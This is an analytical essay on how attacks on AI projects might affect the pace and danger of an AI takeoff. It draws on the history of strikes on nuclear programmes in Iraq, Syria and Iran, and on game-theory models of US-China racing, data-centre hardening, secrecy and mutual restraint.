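Iran doesn't appear to have rebuilt the nuclear sites that the US and Israel struck. In late October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). American officials believed in July that Iran had not truly restarted its programme, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Raw Story's *Trump just turbocharged Iran's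 nuclear ambitions in a big way* (2026). This counts against the prediction that an advanced programme would recover quickly, at least while its rivals are still willing to bomb it.

But Grossi's statement covers only what the agency can see. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the first strikes, and in October 2025 Grossi said the agency was relying on satellite images, which show only a limited amount (Newsday, 2025). Iran might also have no reason to repair a wrecked plant if it could work somewhere safer.

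Iran still has the most valuable product of its earlier work, 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, and getting natural uranium to 60% takes well over nine-tenths of the work of getting it to 90%. Grossi has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. About half of it is thought to lie underground at Isfahan, and nobody outside Iran has verified what has happened to it since the strikes. *Five Months of War Have Not Stopped Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, quoted experts in August who thought Iran could still build a bomb in under a year.

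Iran planned an enrichment plant at Isfahan before the bombing. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the strikes started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, but the strikes stopped the inspection, and Iran has refused one ever since. In November 2026 the IAEA said it was increasingly concerned about the plant, which it had never inspected and whose exact location it didn't know.

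Iran was already cooperating poorly before the strikes. *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (UN News, 2025) reported Grossi's complaints about it in June 2025. Cooperation became much worse after the strikes, and worse again after the second war began. Between the two, inspectors regained some access, and by November 2025 they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). In July 2026, after the second war had begun, DiCarlo told the Security Council that the agency had reported no field inspections under Iran's main safeguards agreement (*USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*, 2026). In the quarter before November 2026, according to Murphy, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant.

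It is harder to tell whether Iran now wants a bomb more than before. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said in October 2025 that he would support building one if he could return to the 1990s, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (2026). By June 2026 Western officials thought a secret Iranian bomb project was more likely than before the first strikes. The Yeshiva World's *Threat Of Iran Pursuing Nuclear Weapons Higher Now Than Before War*, which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that prominent regime figures were calling for Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build the bomb.

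American intelligence agencies also judged that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was far more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father had been. Most of the evidence for his views dates from before the war, so the war probably didn't form them. But he came to power because the attacks killed his father. So an attack can make a government more determined by changing who runs it, even if nobody in it changes their mind.

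### Pace, determination and visibility

The record on pace mildly favours the view that shocks would slow a takeoff. Nearly every strike that hit its target caused some delay, and Iraq, Syria and Iran all still lacked a bomb in late 2026. Delays were short where a country could replace what it lost. In November 1943 Allied bombers hit a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, which set production back by only a few months. Delays were longer where a country lost its only route to a bomb, as Syria did, or feared that anything it rebuilt would be bombed again, as Iran may.

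An attack can make a government more determined to get a weapon even if it leaves the government less able to pursue one. The evidence on determination points towards the amplifying view, but it is weaker because outsiders have to infer what leaders want. Iraq is the strongest case, since Saddam spent far more after the strike. Syria apparently gave up. Iran's leaders talk more openly about a bomb but haven't visibly started to build one, perhaps partly because they expect another attack if they do.

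The most consistent effect of open attacks was that outsiders could see less of the programme. Iraq moved its work out of the inspectors' sight, Syria bulldozed its site, and Iran shut inspectors out. Rivals who can't see a programme may assume the worst, but they may also underestimate it. Braut-Hegghammer warns in the Belfer Center brief that a strike can give outsiders a false sense of security, and Iraq used the ruins of Osirak to create one. The coalition that bombed Iraq in 1991 missed some nuclear sites partly because it didn't know they existed.

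The hazard of further shocks is easier to check than any leader's intentions, because historians can count the later attacks on each programme.

| Programme | Attacks on it |
|---|---|
| German heavy water production in Norway | 1942, 1943, 1944 |
| Iraq | 1980, 1981, 1991, 1993, 1998 |
| Syria | 2007 |
| Iran, since 2025 | 2025, 2026 |

Only Syria's programme, which it seems to have abandoned, escaped a second attack. The first attacks didn't necessarily cause the later ones, since states bomb the programmes that frighten them most, and those would have been likely targets anyway. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait also explains the 1991 strikes better than the attack on Osirak does. Iran is the more worrying example. Donald Trump said the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" its programme, but eight months later he gave the need to deny Iran a bomb as a major reason for going to war. By July 2026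 Israeli intelligence reportedly believed Iran was moving centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site that Iran had been digging since before the strikes. Trump responded by talking openly about bombing that site too.

Repeated strikes might still hold a programme back for as long as they continue. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that this can last and thinks a strike needs to come with a political offer, because otherwise the target has no reason to stop. In July 2026, American analysts similarly thought the continuing strikes on Iran were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

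### How far the record applies to AI

In most of these cases the stronger state attacked the weaker one. Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq and Syria, as did both Israel and the United States when they bombed Iran. MAIM mainly concerns a follower attacking a leader, and the nuclear record has few good examples of that. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, when neither had nuclear weapons, but those raids were part of a war already under way.

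Attacks on nuclear-armed states are rarer still. Fuhrmann finds that American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and that the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but neither attack happened. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 but missed. Since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, this history suggests that an open strike by one on the other is unlikely, and it offers little evidence of how either would react to one. Covert sabotage faces fewer such obstacles, so Stuxnet may be a better guide than Osirak to what would happen between them.

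Large data centres are as easy to find as Osirak was, but a leading AI company has several, and the United States and China can both build more. By Braut-Hegghammer's reasoning, advanced states like these would rebuild. Replacing the chips could be harder. Much of Iraq's delay came from France's refusal to supply another reactor, and an AI developer would face a similar delay only if its chip suppliers cut it off. The United States already restricts China's supply, but American companies would probably keep buying from Taiwan after an attack unless Taiwan itself was attacked.

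Model weights are somewhat like Iran's enriched uranium, since both store the result of past work and remain useful after the equipment that made them is gone. But Iran has one stockpile, which a bomb could bury or inspectors could remove. Weights can be copied, so an attacker couldn't be sure of destroying them all, and inspectors couldn't easily prove that none were left. Weights are also easier to steal than uranium, so a rival that fears falling behind in AI could steal them instead of turning to sabotage, an option Israel never had with Iraq.

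Private ownership may make AI developers less likely than Iraq to respond with secrecy. A private AI company earns money by selling access to its models, and each release reveals something about its progress to rivals. It would lose income by hiding its work, whereas Iraq's government had no sales to lose by hiding its centrifuges. But a government could order a company to stop releasing its best models almost immediately, while Iraq needed years to build hidden factories. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, so an angry government would have no inspectors to expel. But there would also be no French technicians on site to show a rival that its most alarming estimate was wrong.

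The greatest difference between these cases and a fast AI takeoff is speed. Iraq took most of a decade to build a large secret programme in response to the Osirak strike, and a fast takeoff would be over long before then. A state attacked early in an 18-month takeoff might have time to move its work and tighten secrecy, but hardly to multiply its research staff seventeenfold. This favours the damping view, provided that the attack removes enough compute to matter. But a loss of visibility takes effect at once. In November 2026 the Western powers complained that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium for a year and a half. If a strike on an AI project led to a blackout of the same length, the attacker would see almost nothing of its rival's progress for the whole takeoff.

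## Whether hardened and secret projects calm rivals or provoke them

A government that has lost a data centre to a rival's attack can harden the next one with concrete, air defences and better computer security, or hide it. It would probably do some of both. Hardening makes an attack less likely to succeed, while secrecy leaves the rival unsure what it would be attacking and how urgent the matter is.

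### What protection costs

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. An ordinary one usually takes one to two years, so an underground one would take three to ten. Even at the pace of xAI's Colossus project, which took 122 days, it would take 12 to 20 months. A government that started building one after an attack would finish late in an 18-month takeoff at best.

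In that time it could more easily spread its chips among existing sites, add air defences and keep hackers out. Delaney thinks American AI development might continue under attack through distributed training, which splits one training run between several sites, but that the switch would take enough time and money to let China catch up. Hardening a site also doesn't protect a model from tampering. China could plant a hidden flaw in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and American commanders might then hesitate to use the model for anything sensitive.

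Strict security slows the research too. Defending against all the present weaknesses would "trade off heavily with competitiveness", according to Hendrycks and Khoja, who give no figure. If, for illustration, it made research 25% slower, a project would lose three months of progress in a year. In the earlier example, an attack that halved the leader's compute for a year set it back about five months. Counting only lost time, perfect protection would be worth having if the government thought such an attack more than 60% likely that year. With a 10% slowdown, the threshold would be 24%.

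A country that has just been attacked might well put the chance that high. Its project would then be both harder to stop and slower. The slowdown would last as long as the security did, whereas the effect of bomb damage fades as new chips arrive. Hardening's effect on pace therefore supports the damping view, but its effect on the hazard is much more disputed.

### Missile shields and missile submarines

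Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to harden their AI projects heavily. Under MAIM, rivals tolerate each other's AI work because they could disable it if they had to. If a project could not be disabled, rivals would lose that assurance and see the project as preparation for a bid for dominance. The proposal's precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A country with good enough defences could have launched a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so each side stayed vulnerable to reassure the other.

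At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller draw a different lesson from the same history. Their AGI Rideout strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. They offer it as a way to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the AI race takes, not as a way to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also from RAND, explains why resilience might calm a rival. Secure second-strike forces left neither superpower with anything to gain from striking first, and Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses this by basing stability on the first strike. Mazarr's alternative, called a Resilient Equilibrium, combines a mutual promise of restraint with enough resilience to make an attack pointless and a wide range of means to retaliate. Under it, the United States would also keep investing so as not to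 fall far behind, watch China's progress closely, and prepare the whole of society for harm caused by AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues see a hardened data centre as something like a missile shield, while the RAND researchers see it as something like a missile submarine. The submarine comparison is imperfect. A submarine steadies a rivalry because it can survive an attack and retaliate, and it doesn't become more dangerous while it waits. An AI project that survives an attack keeps improving, so a rival that expects the project to be able to disarm it within a year will fear the project's survival.

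Mazarr answers that superintelligence should arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and that it will take years to turn new discoveries into factories and weapons. Most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a similar expectation, that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. But Mazarr concedes that a single sharp threshold could change all this, and that leaders might act on a mistaken belief in one. His reassurance is weakest in a fast takeoff, because much of the progress comes at the end.

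Resilience is more likely to calm rivals in a fast takeoff if Fearon is right that AI can't undo nuclear deterrence, because a rival that can still retaliate loses little when the leader buries its data centres. The rival would still have to believe during a crisis that it could retaliate, and the leader could help by leaving the rival's nuclear forces alone.

The treaty analogy is also imperfect because a missile shield exists to stop missiles, while security at an AI laboratory also keeps out thieves and terrorists. A promise to stay exposed would therefore give up more than a promise not to build a shield. Analysts also disagree about how exposed AI projects already are. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, while Hendrycks and Khoja think of the target as a few enormous data centres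 that train the most advanced models. If Mazarr is right, hardening takes away an option that rivals hardly had.

Hardening might also push rivals towards worse attacks. Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks ends with nuclear detonations high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across the continent and set AI back by years. American defences probably couldn't intercept every warhead. Delaney considers such an attack far less likely than a cyberattack, but it would be one of the few options left against a bunker that keeps out hackers and conventional missiles, because the bunker wouldn't protect the power grid. Hardening could therefore make attacks rarer but much more severe.

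### The danger during construction

Both sides of this argument mostly compare an exposed project with a fully hardened one, but a rival also has to decide what to do while the project is being hardened.

Suppose that stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 to the rival, and that the rival would lose 30 by attacking, counting retaliation and the risk of war. The rival thinks the project has a 50% chance of turning out to be dangerous, and expects to know for certain in a year. While the project is exposed, an attack has an 80% chance of success. Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 10. Waiting lets the rival attack only if the project proves dangerous, which is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 100 − 30) = 25.

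| Situation | Attack now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project stays exposed | 10 | 25 | Wait |
| In a year, a bunker will cut an attack's chance of success to 20% | 10 | 0 | Attack now |
| The same bunker, but stopping the project is worth only 50 | −10 | 0 | Wait |

Once the bunker was finished, an attack would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10, so the rival would leave even a dangerous project alone. This is the calm that Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr hope for. But the rival can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack before the bunker is finished, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. A weaker bunker that left an attack with a 60% chance of success would not create this reason to attack early, because waiting would still be worth 15.

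The last row of the table gives the case for hardening early, before a rival thinks the project could be decisive. Hardening in response to a shock in the middle of a takeoff is the worst timing, because the stakes are highest and rivals can most easily interpret the construction as a bid for dominance. Trump's talk of bombing Pickaxe Mountain, the underground site in Iran, fits this pattern. Measures that take weeks, such as better computer security, give rivals much less time to respond than building a tunnel does.

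### What rivals can still see

These sums assume that the rival will eventually learn whether the project is dangerous, which secrecy makes less likely. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence from West Point's Modern War Institute, lists "threshold observability" among the most obvious differences between the AI and nuclear rivalries. States can often see a missile site, but they may not see clearly how far a rival's AI has advanced.

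Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers explains why a rival's AI progress is hard to measure even when nobody is hiding much. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, model designs and ways of using data can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model for considerably less than American developers were spending, and the model's release in January 2025 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress may also come in spurts too quick for an intelligence service to follow, in a dozen or more laboratories at once. Spying is also provocative, because someone who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it too.

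American analysts could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. They might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud service, or they might miss a new model design that put China in front. Arnold worries most about what each side expects of the other. If a government thinks its rival will attack as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, it has a reason to attack first.

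Secrecy makes an intelligence service more likely both to miss real bids for dominance and to raise false alarms. Suppose one rival project in twenty is a real bid, and the service catches 80% of real bids but wrongly flags 10% of harmless projects. Its alarms will be right about 30% of the time. If secrecy cuts the detection rate to 50% and raises the false alarm rate to 20%, they will be right only 12% of the time. The chance that an unflagged project is a real bid also rises, from 1.2% to 3.2%.

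Whether secrecy calms the rival or provokes it depends on the stakes. Assume, as before, that an attack has a cost of 30 and an 80% chance of success. If stopping a real bid is worth 200, an alarm justifies an attack with the better intelligence (0.30 × 0.8 × 200 = 48) but not with the worse (0.12 × 0.8 × 200 = 19), so secrecy prevents an attack. If stopping a real bid is worth 1,500, secrecy makes even an unflagged project worth attacking (0.032 × 0.8 × 1,500 = 38), which it wasn't with the better intelligence. Governments that see AI as one contest among many may therefore hesitate to attack when their intelligence is poor, while those that see it as a matter of survival may attack anyway.

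Mazarr's proposal calls for the fullest possible knowledge of Chinese AI but also for hiding and dispersing American AI. If China followed the same advice, both governments would know less about each other's AI. Mazarr could drop the hiding and keep the rest, because a dispersed and well-defended industry can survive an attack without being secret. But Iran's refusal to let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites suggests that a government under attack would be reluctant to protect its industry without also hiding it.

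If an attack led the United States to close up, China would lose more information about its rival than the United States would lose if China did the same. Arnold thinks China currently has an easier time spying, because American laboratories have lax security and an open society is easier to spy on, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a state that watches for spies. Chinese companies do release many of their models openly, though, so outsiders can learn something from those.

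### Finding a hidden data centre

A large secret project needs chips, and states can try to account for them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could therefore have at most roughly a million chips, and would almost certainly have far fewer, since the untraced chips may belong to many owners.

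Researchers often use a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, as a test case. Such a site would be hard to hide, but nobody can rule out a secret one with full confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a site that size would draw about 130 megawatts, roughly twice the capacity of the Yandex site at Kaluga. Analysts could look for that much power on the public grid, but a government could probably generate it in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

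The chance of finding a secret data centre also depends on when the search happens. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train models on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. It probably could, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Satellites tracking cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would probably detect the construction. Once the site was running, maintenance visits might be the only remaining sign of it. A data centre in a mine, with its own power supply, would be much easier to maintain than an underwater one, and its builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining, but it may be easier to find afterwards.

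So a rival is most likely to discover a hidden site during construction, when the site is also easiest to destroy. This makes construction still more dangerous. But a state that finished its hidden site before anyone was looking would be fairly safe from discovery.

Even if a project's sites are hidden, spies, whistleblowers or careless employees could reveal it, as could the records of companies that supply specialised parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that inspections and satellite images, including infrared ones, would struggle to detect sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden and whose operators keep secrets well. But a project spread over many small sites would need many accomplices, any of whom might talk.

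Rivals who find a data centre may still not know what it is being used for, though. Barnett and Scher's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), points out that huge training runs could be fairly easy to detect and sabotage, while dangerous capabilities that needed only a little extra training of an existing model might give rivals almost no warning. A government could therefore secretly run recursive AI self-improvement in a data centre that everybody knows about. Counting chips puts a limit on the size of a secret project, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about half a per cent of the chips produced, measured in H100 equivalents. How far such a project could get depends on whether better software can make up for missing compute, which is still unsettled.

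### How long rivals have to react

According to Barnett and Scher, a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if states can detect a dangerous project, decide how to respond, and act in less total time than the project needs to break out. Breaking out means advancing in secret beyond the level that rivals will accept.

Abecassis doubts that it would, because a recursion might move too fast, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect one to last months to years. Hendrycks has also written on social media that other states could notice such a project and interrupt it. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days.

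Even if a recursion takes months, rivals might not have enough time to respond. Suppose a government needs three months to notice a recursion, one to decide what to do and one to carry out the sabotage. A recursion that takes a year would leave ample time for all three steps. In Gan's scenario, a rival that recognised the danger only when AI had covered half the distance would have three months left. Secrecy would lengthen the first step and hardening the last, so a shock that led to both could eliminate a comfortable margin.

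Foreign governments may also take longer than expected to notice a rival's AI progress, because they have to judge it from a distance. Abecassis points out that a model trained to be good at programming will probably be good at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training has finished.

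Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to see violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. He would put the red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of chips in data centres, where monitoring is practical. This would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja, who are also open to earlier red lines, think transparency between states would have to come first.

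### Security that is neither too weak nor too strong

Rivals learn about each other's projects mostly through spies, who depend on imperfect security. Barnett and Scher write that for a standoff based on sabotage to last, security must be strong enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. Delaney uses the same reasoning to argue for keeping security below the highest level.

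Today's companies probably have weak security. A RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) found that keeping determined states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. A private laboratory that improved its security on its own could therefore stop most criminals but remain open to foreign intelligence services, which is roughly the condition the standoff depends on. A government that took over the laboratory after an attack would try to keep those services out.

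The range of acceptable security may also narrow without any attack. If AI gives criminal groups the hacking skills that only states have now, defences good enough to stop the criminals will stop many states as well. Countries with weaker intelligence services would be the first to lose their view of rival projects. Barnett and Scher ask whether states could also eventually run out of sabotage methods, since each use of a method teaches the victim how to block it.

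Barnett and Scher consider several ways to keep such a standoff stable. States could let rivals monitor them, as members of the Treaty on Open Skies did by allowing each other's reconnaissance flights over their territory. They could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could also ban data centres in bunkers and on submarines. Even with such measures, Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt to frontier AI, rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high, as they do for an American national project.

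Some of these measures would be much harder to introduce after a shock. Barnett and Scher suggest that a secret data centre would be much less likely if the major powers started tracking the location of every AI chip now. A government that had just lost a data centre would be reluctant to disclose where its others were, and tracking that began then would miss any chips it had already hidden.

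## Whether leaders respond to a shock by slowing down or by racing

After an attack on its AI industry, a government could agree to limit its own work if its rival does the same, or it could speed up. No government has yet faced this choice over advanced AI, so the evidence comes from game theory and from exercises in which people play leaders. This evidence suggests that the response depends less on the damage than on what leaders believe about AI and about each other.

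### Why both sides sabotage in Root's games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, each state chooses once whether to cooperate with the other or sabotage it. Both economies grow fastest if both states cooperate, but Root shows that both will choose sabotage. The later games add powerful new weapons, repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and a shared risk of catastrophe. The table illustrates most of these games with invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

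| Game | Both cooperate | Only one attacks: attacker gets | Only one attacks: victim gets | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between cooperation and sabotage | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with powerful new weapons | 4 | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| Pre-emptive strikes instead of sabotage | 4 | 9 | −5 | −1 |
| Pre-emptive strikes with a shared risk of catastrophe | 4 | 3 | −11 | −7 |

In the top row, a state gets 5 from sabotage and 4 from cooperation if its rival cooperates, and 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation if its rival sabotages. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because sabotage is better whatever the rival does, so both states end up with 2 when they could have had 4 by cooperating.

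Root then supposes that AI breakthroughs could produce "wonder weapons", which in the table make it much better to get ahead and much worse to fall behind. Sabotage now beats cooperation by four points instead of one, so any agreement would have to offer far more to change either government's mind.

Root finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse too. This is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. With the payoffs in the top row, a state that starts sabotaging gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, once its rival retaliates. Cooperation can therefore last if each round has at least a one in three chance of leading to another. The new weapons raise the immediate gain to 4, which raises that threshold to two in three. If the weapons also let their owner prevent retaliation, the threat of punishment disappears. This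 is one way repetition could fail to help, and it fits Cotton-Barratt's worry that a takeoff would free the leader from the need to keep promises.

Pre-emptive strikes lead to a worse result than sabotage. Each state prefers to strike, whatever the other does, so both end up with −1. Root finds a way to avoid this outcome only after adding risks that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that don't do what their makers intend. If those risks lower each state's payoff by 6 whenever either attacks, as in the bottom row, a state that attacks alone gets 3, less than the 4 it would get if both cooperated. Root thinks such risks could lead the two states to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from spreading.

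But in every row of the table, a state that expects an attack does better by attacking too. A shared fear of catastrophe can therefore keep two states from starting to sabotage each other, but it may not get them to stop once one has discovered the other's sabotage. Mutual sabotage could still slow AI progress by damaging both states' projects. In the earlier illustration, *p*, the pace of progress, would fall, while *r*, the hazard at any given pace, would rise.

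### The condition for mutual restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also at RAND, gives the exact condition under which two countries might both hold back. In its model, each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating by giving safety less priority. One country reaches human-level AI first and gains *A*, while the other gains *B* by adopting the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse, loss of control and war.

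Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%. A country's average payoff then depends on *c* as follows.

| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, *c* = 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate, *c* = 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Hold back, *c* = 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate, *c* = 30 | 50 | 30 |

With the lower cost, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. With the higher cost, a country should hold back if its rival does and accelerate if its rival does. Abraham and colleagues show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever

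(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is the gain from hurrying, which is 20 in this example. If *c* is greater than 20, mutual restraint becomes stable, but a race is stable too, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

In the model, restraint also depends on how much a government trusts its rival. Accelerating brings a gain of 20 whether or not the rival accelerates. It adds the cost *c* only if the rival holds back, because a rival that accelerates has already imposed that cost on both countries. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *t* × *c* is greater than 20, where *t* is the chance that the rival holds back. If *c* is 30, a government must be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back.

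A shock could change any of these quantities. Suppose a government is 80% confident in its rival and so holds back. If sabotage cuts that confidence to 50%, the government will accelerate, even though AI is no safer and no more valuable than before. At 50% confidence, it would hold back only if it put the cost of catastrophe above 40. If the attack also convinced its leaders that coming first was worth 180 instead of 100, the gain from hurrying would double and that threshold would rise to 80. A shock that made AI look more dangerous would raise *c* and favour restraint.

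The shock would have to frighten both governments, though. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries agree about the benefits and risks. If one government thinks the cost is 30 and the other thinks it is 10, the less worried government will accelerate whatever happens, and the more worried one will accelerate too if it understands this. An accident that only one country takes seriously may therefore change very little.

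### Whether one country's restraint makes anyone safer

Analysts who use similar game-theory models reach opposite conclusions partly because they disagree about how much danger each racer adds. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a state gains no safety by waiting. Abraham and colleagues are a little more hopeful because, in their model, two countries avoid the extra danger if both hold back. But a country that holds back alone still gains no safety.

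That result depends on their assumption that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one, which they say later work could change. Suppose the cost is 30 if one country accelerates and 60 if both do. Against a rival that accelerates, holding back is worth 10 and accelerating is worth 0. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does, and neither country needs to trust the other. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Their claim is easiest to defend if each additional racer makes a catastrophe much more likely.

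It is hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth. If the main danger is a single runaway AI system, one reckless developer may be enough to cause the catastrophe, and a second adds less risk. If the main danger is terrorists getting hold of powerful models, or two governments frightening each other into war, a second racer probably adds a good deal of risk.

Hurrying might also not help a country come first. Abraham and colleagues note that faster development could cause minor accidents, and that the public backlash could stall the country that hurried. In the example, if that raised the slower country's chance of coming first from 25% to 40%, the gain from hurrying would fall from 20 to 8. The gain would also shrink if a country that came second could benefit from the first one's efforts.

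### When the race lasts many rounds

In reality governments can change course many times before anyone builds human-level AI. Abraham and colleagues therefore also model a race in rounds. In each round there is a chance *p* that nobody reaches human-level AI, and both countries then earn something from ordinary progress before choosing again. (This *p* is a probability and has nothing to do with the pace of progress in the earlier illustration.) Let *C* be what a country earns in a round if both hold back, and *F* what it earns if it alone accelerates. If each country commits to one policy for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable when

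((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (gain from hurrying − *c*) < *C* − *F*

Suppose the gain is 20 and the cost is 10. If there is a 10% chance of human-level AI in each round, restraint is stable as long as it earns at least about 1.1 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 10 more. If the cost is 30 instead, restraint can survive even when accelerating earns more per round, by up to about 1.1 in the early case (10%) and up to 10 in the late one (50%).

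As human-level AI comes closer, ordinary profits matter less to leaders, and they act on what they already believe about its ultimate rewards and dangers. A shock near the end of a takeoff might push a government much harder than the same shock would have a year earlier, towards restraint if the government fears losing control, or towards racing if it mainly fears coming second.

Countries can also base their choices on what the rival has done. Abraham and colleagues consider a policy in which both hold back until either accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Such threats work only if nobody knows which round will be the last. If both knew, neither would fear later punishment in the last round, so both would accelerate then. Knowing that, they would also accelerate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

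If ordinary earnings are the same whatever the countries do, both keep holding back under this policy whenever the cost *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × the gain from hurrying. A country that cheats gets a head start for only one round, but starts a race that eventually imposes the full cost. With a gain of 20 and a 10% chance of human-level AI in each round (*p* = 0.9), any cost above 2 deters cheating, compared with a cost above 20 in the single-choice game.

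Abraham and colleagues assume that a rival notices cheating as soon as a round ends, and they stress that punishment can't work without a way to detect cheating. Their model can be used to calculate how quickly rivals must detect cheating for punishment to deter it. Suppose each round is a month, the gain from hurrying is 20 and the loss is 10. If there is a 10% chance of human-level AI each month, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat can hide it for at least seven months. If the chance rises to 30%, two months is enough. A shock that leads either side to hide its projects therefore weakens restraint most late in a takeoff, when even a short delay in detection makes cheating worthwhile.

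A policy of accelerating permanently after a rival cheats would also be fragile. If a government mistook a software fault for sabotage, or a harmless project for a secret race, restraint would end even though nobody had cheated. A more forgiving policy might survive such mistakes, but a rival could exploit it by cheating occasionally.

### Which beliefs make an attack likely

These models mostly address whether states will race. Burdette and Demelash examine when a state would go further and attack, in a working paper later revised as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They identify four variables that shape a government's decision. The right-hand column of the table adds how an earlier attack might change each one.

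| Variable | A preventive attack is more likely if | Possible effect of an earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect it to be large, fast and lasting | Delays the shift, but may convince leaders that AI is decisive |
| How well force would work | An attack could stop the rival's project | Falls if the rival hardens or disperses its sites |
| The cost of using force | Leaders think they can avoid a general war | Falls if the two states are already fighting |
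| Whether conflict looks inevitable | Leaders expect the rival to attack or coerce them later | Rises, because the rival has shown itself to be hostile |

Suppose a government thinks that a rival with advanced AI would do it 100 units of harm in a conflict, and that such a conflict is 40% likely. Attacking the rival first would have a 50% chance of preventing this harm, but would itself do the government 30 units of harm. The attack would prevent only 20 units on average, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. If an act of sabotage then convinced the government that a later conflict was 80% likely, an attack would prevent 40 units on average and would look worthwhile. Even if its chance of success had fallen to 40%, it would prevent 32. This helps explain how a failed or minor attack could provoke a serious one.

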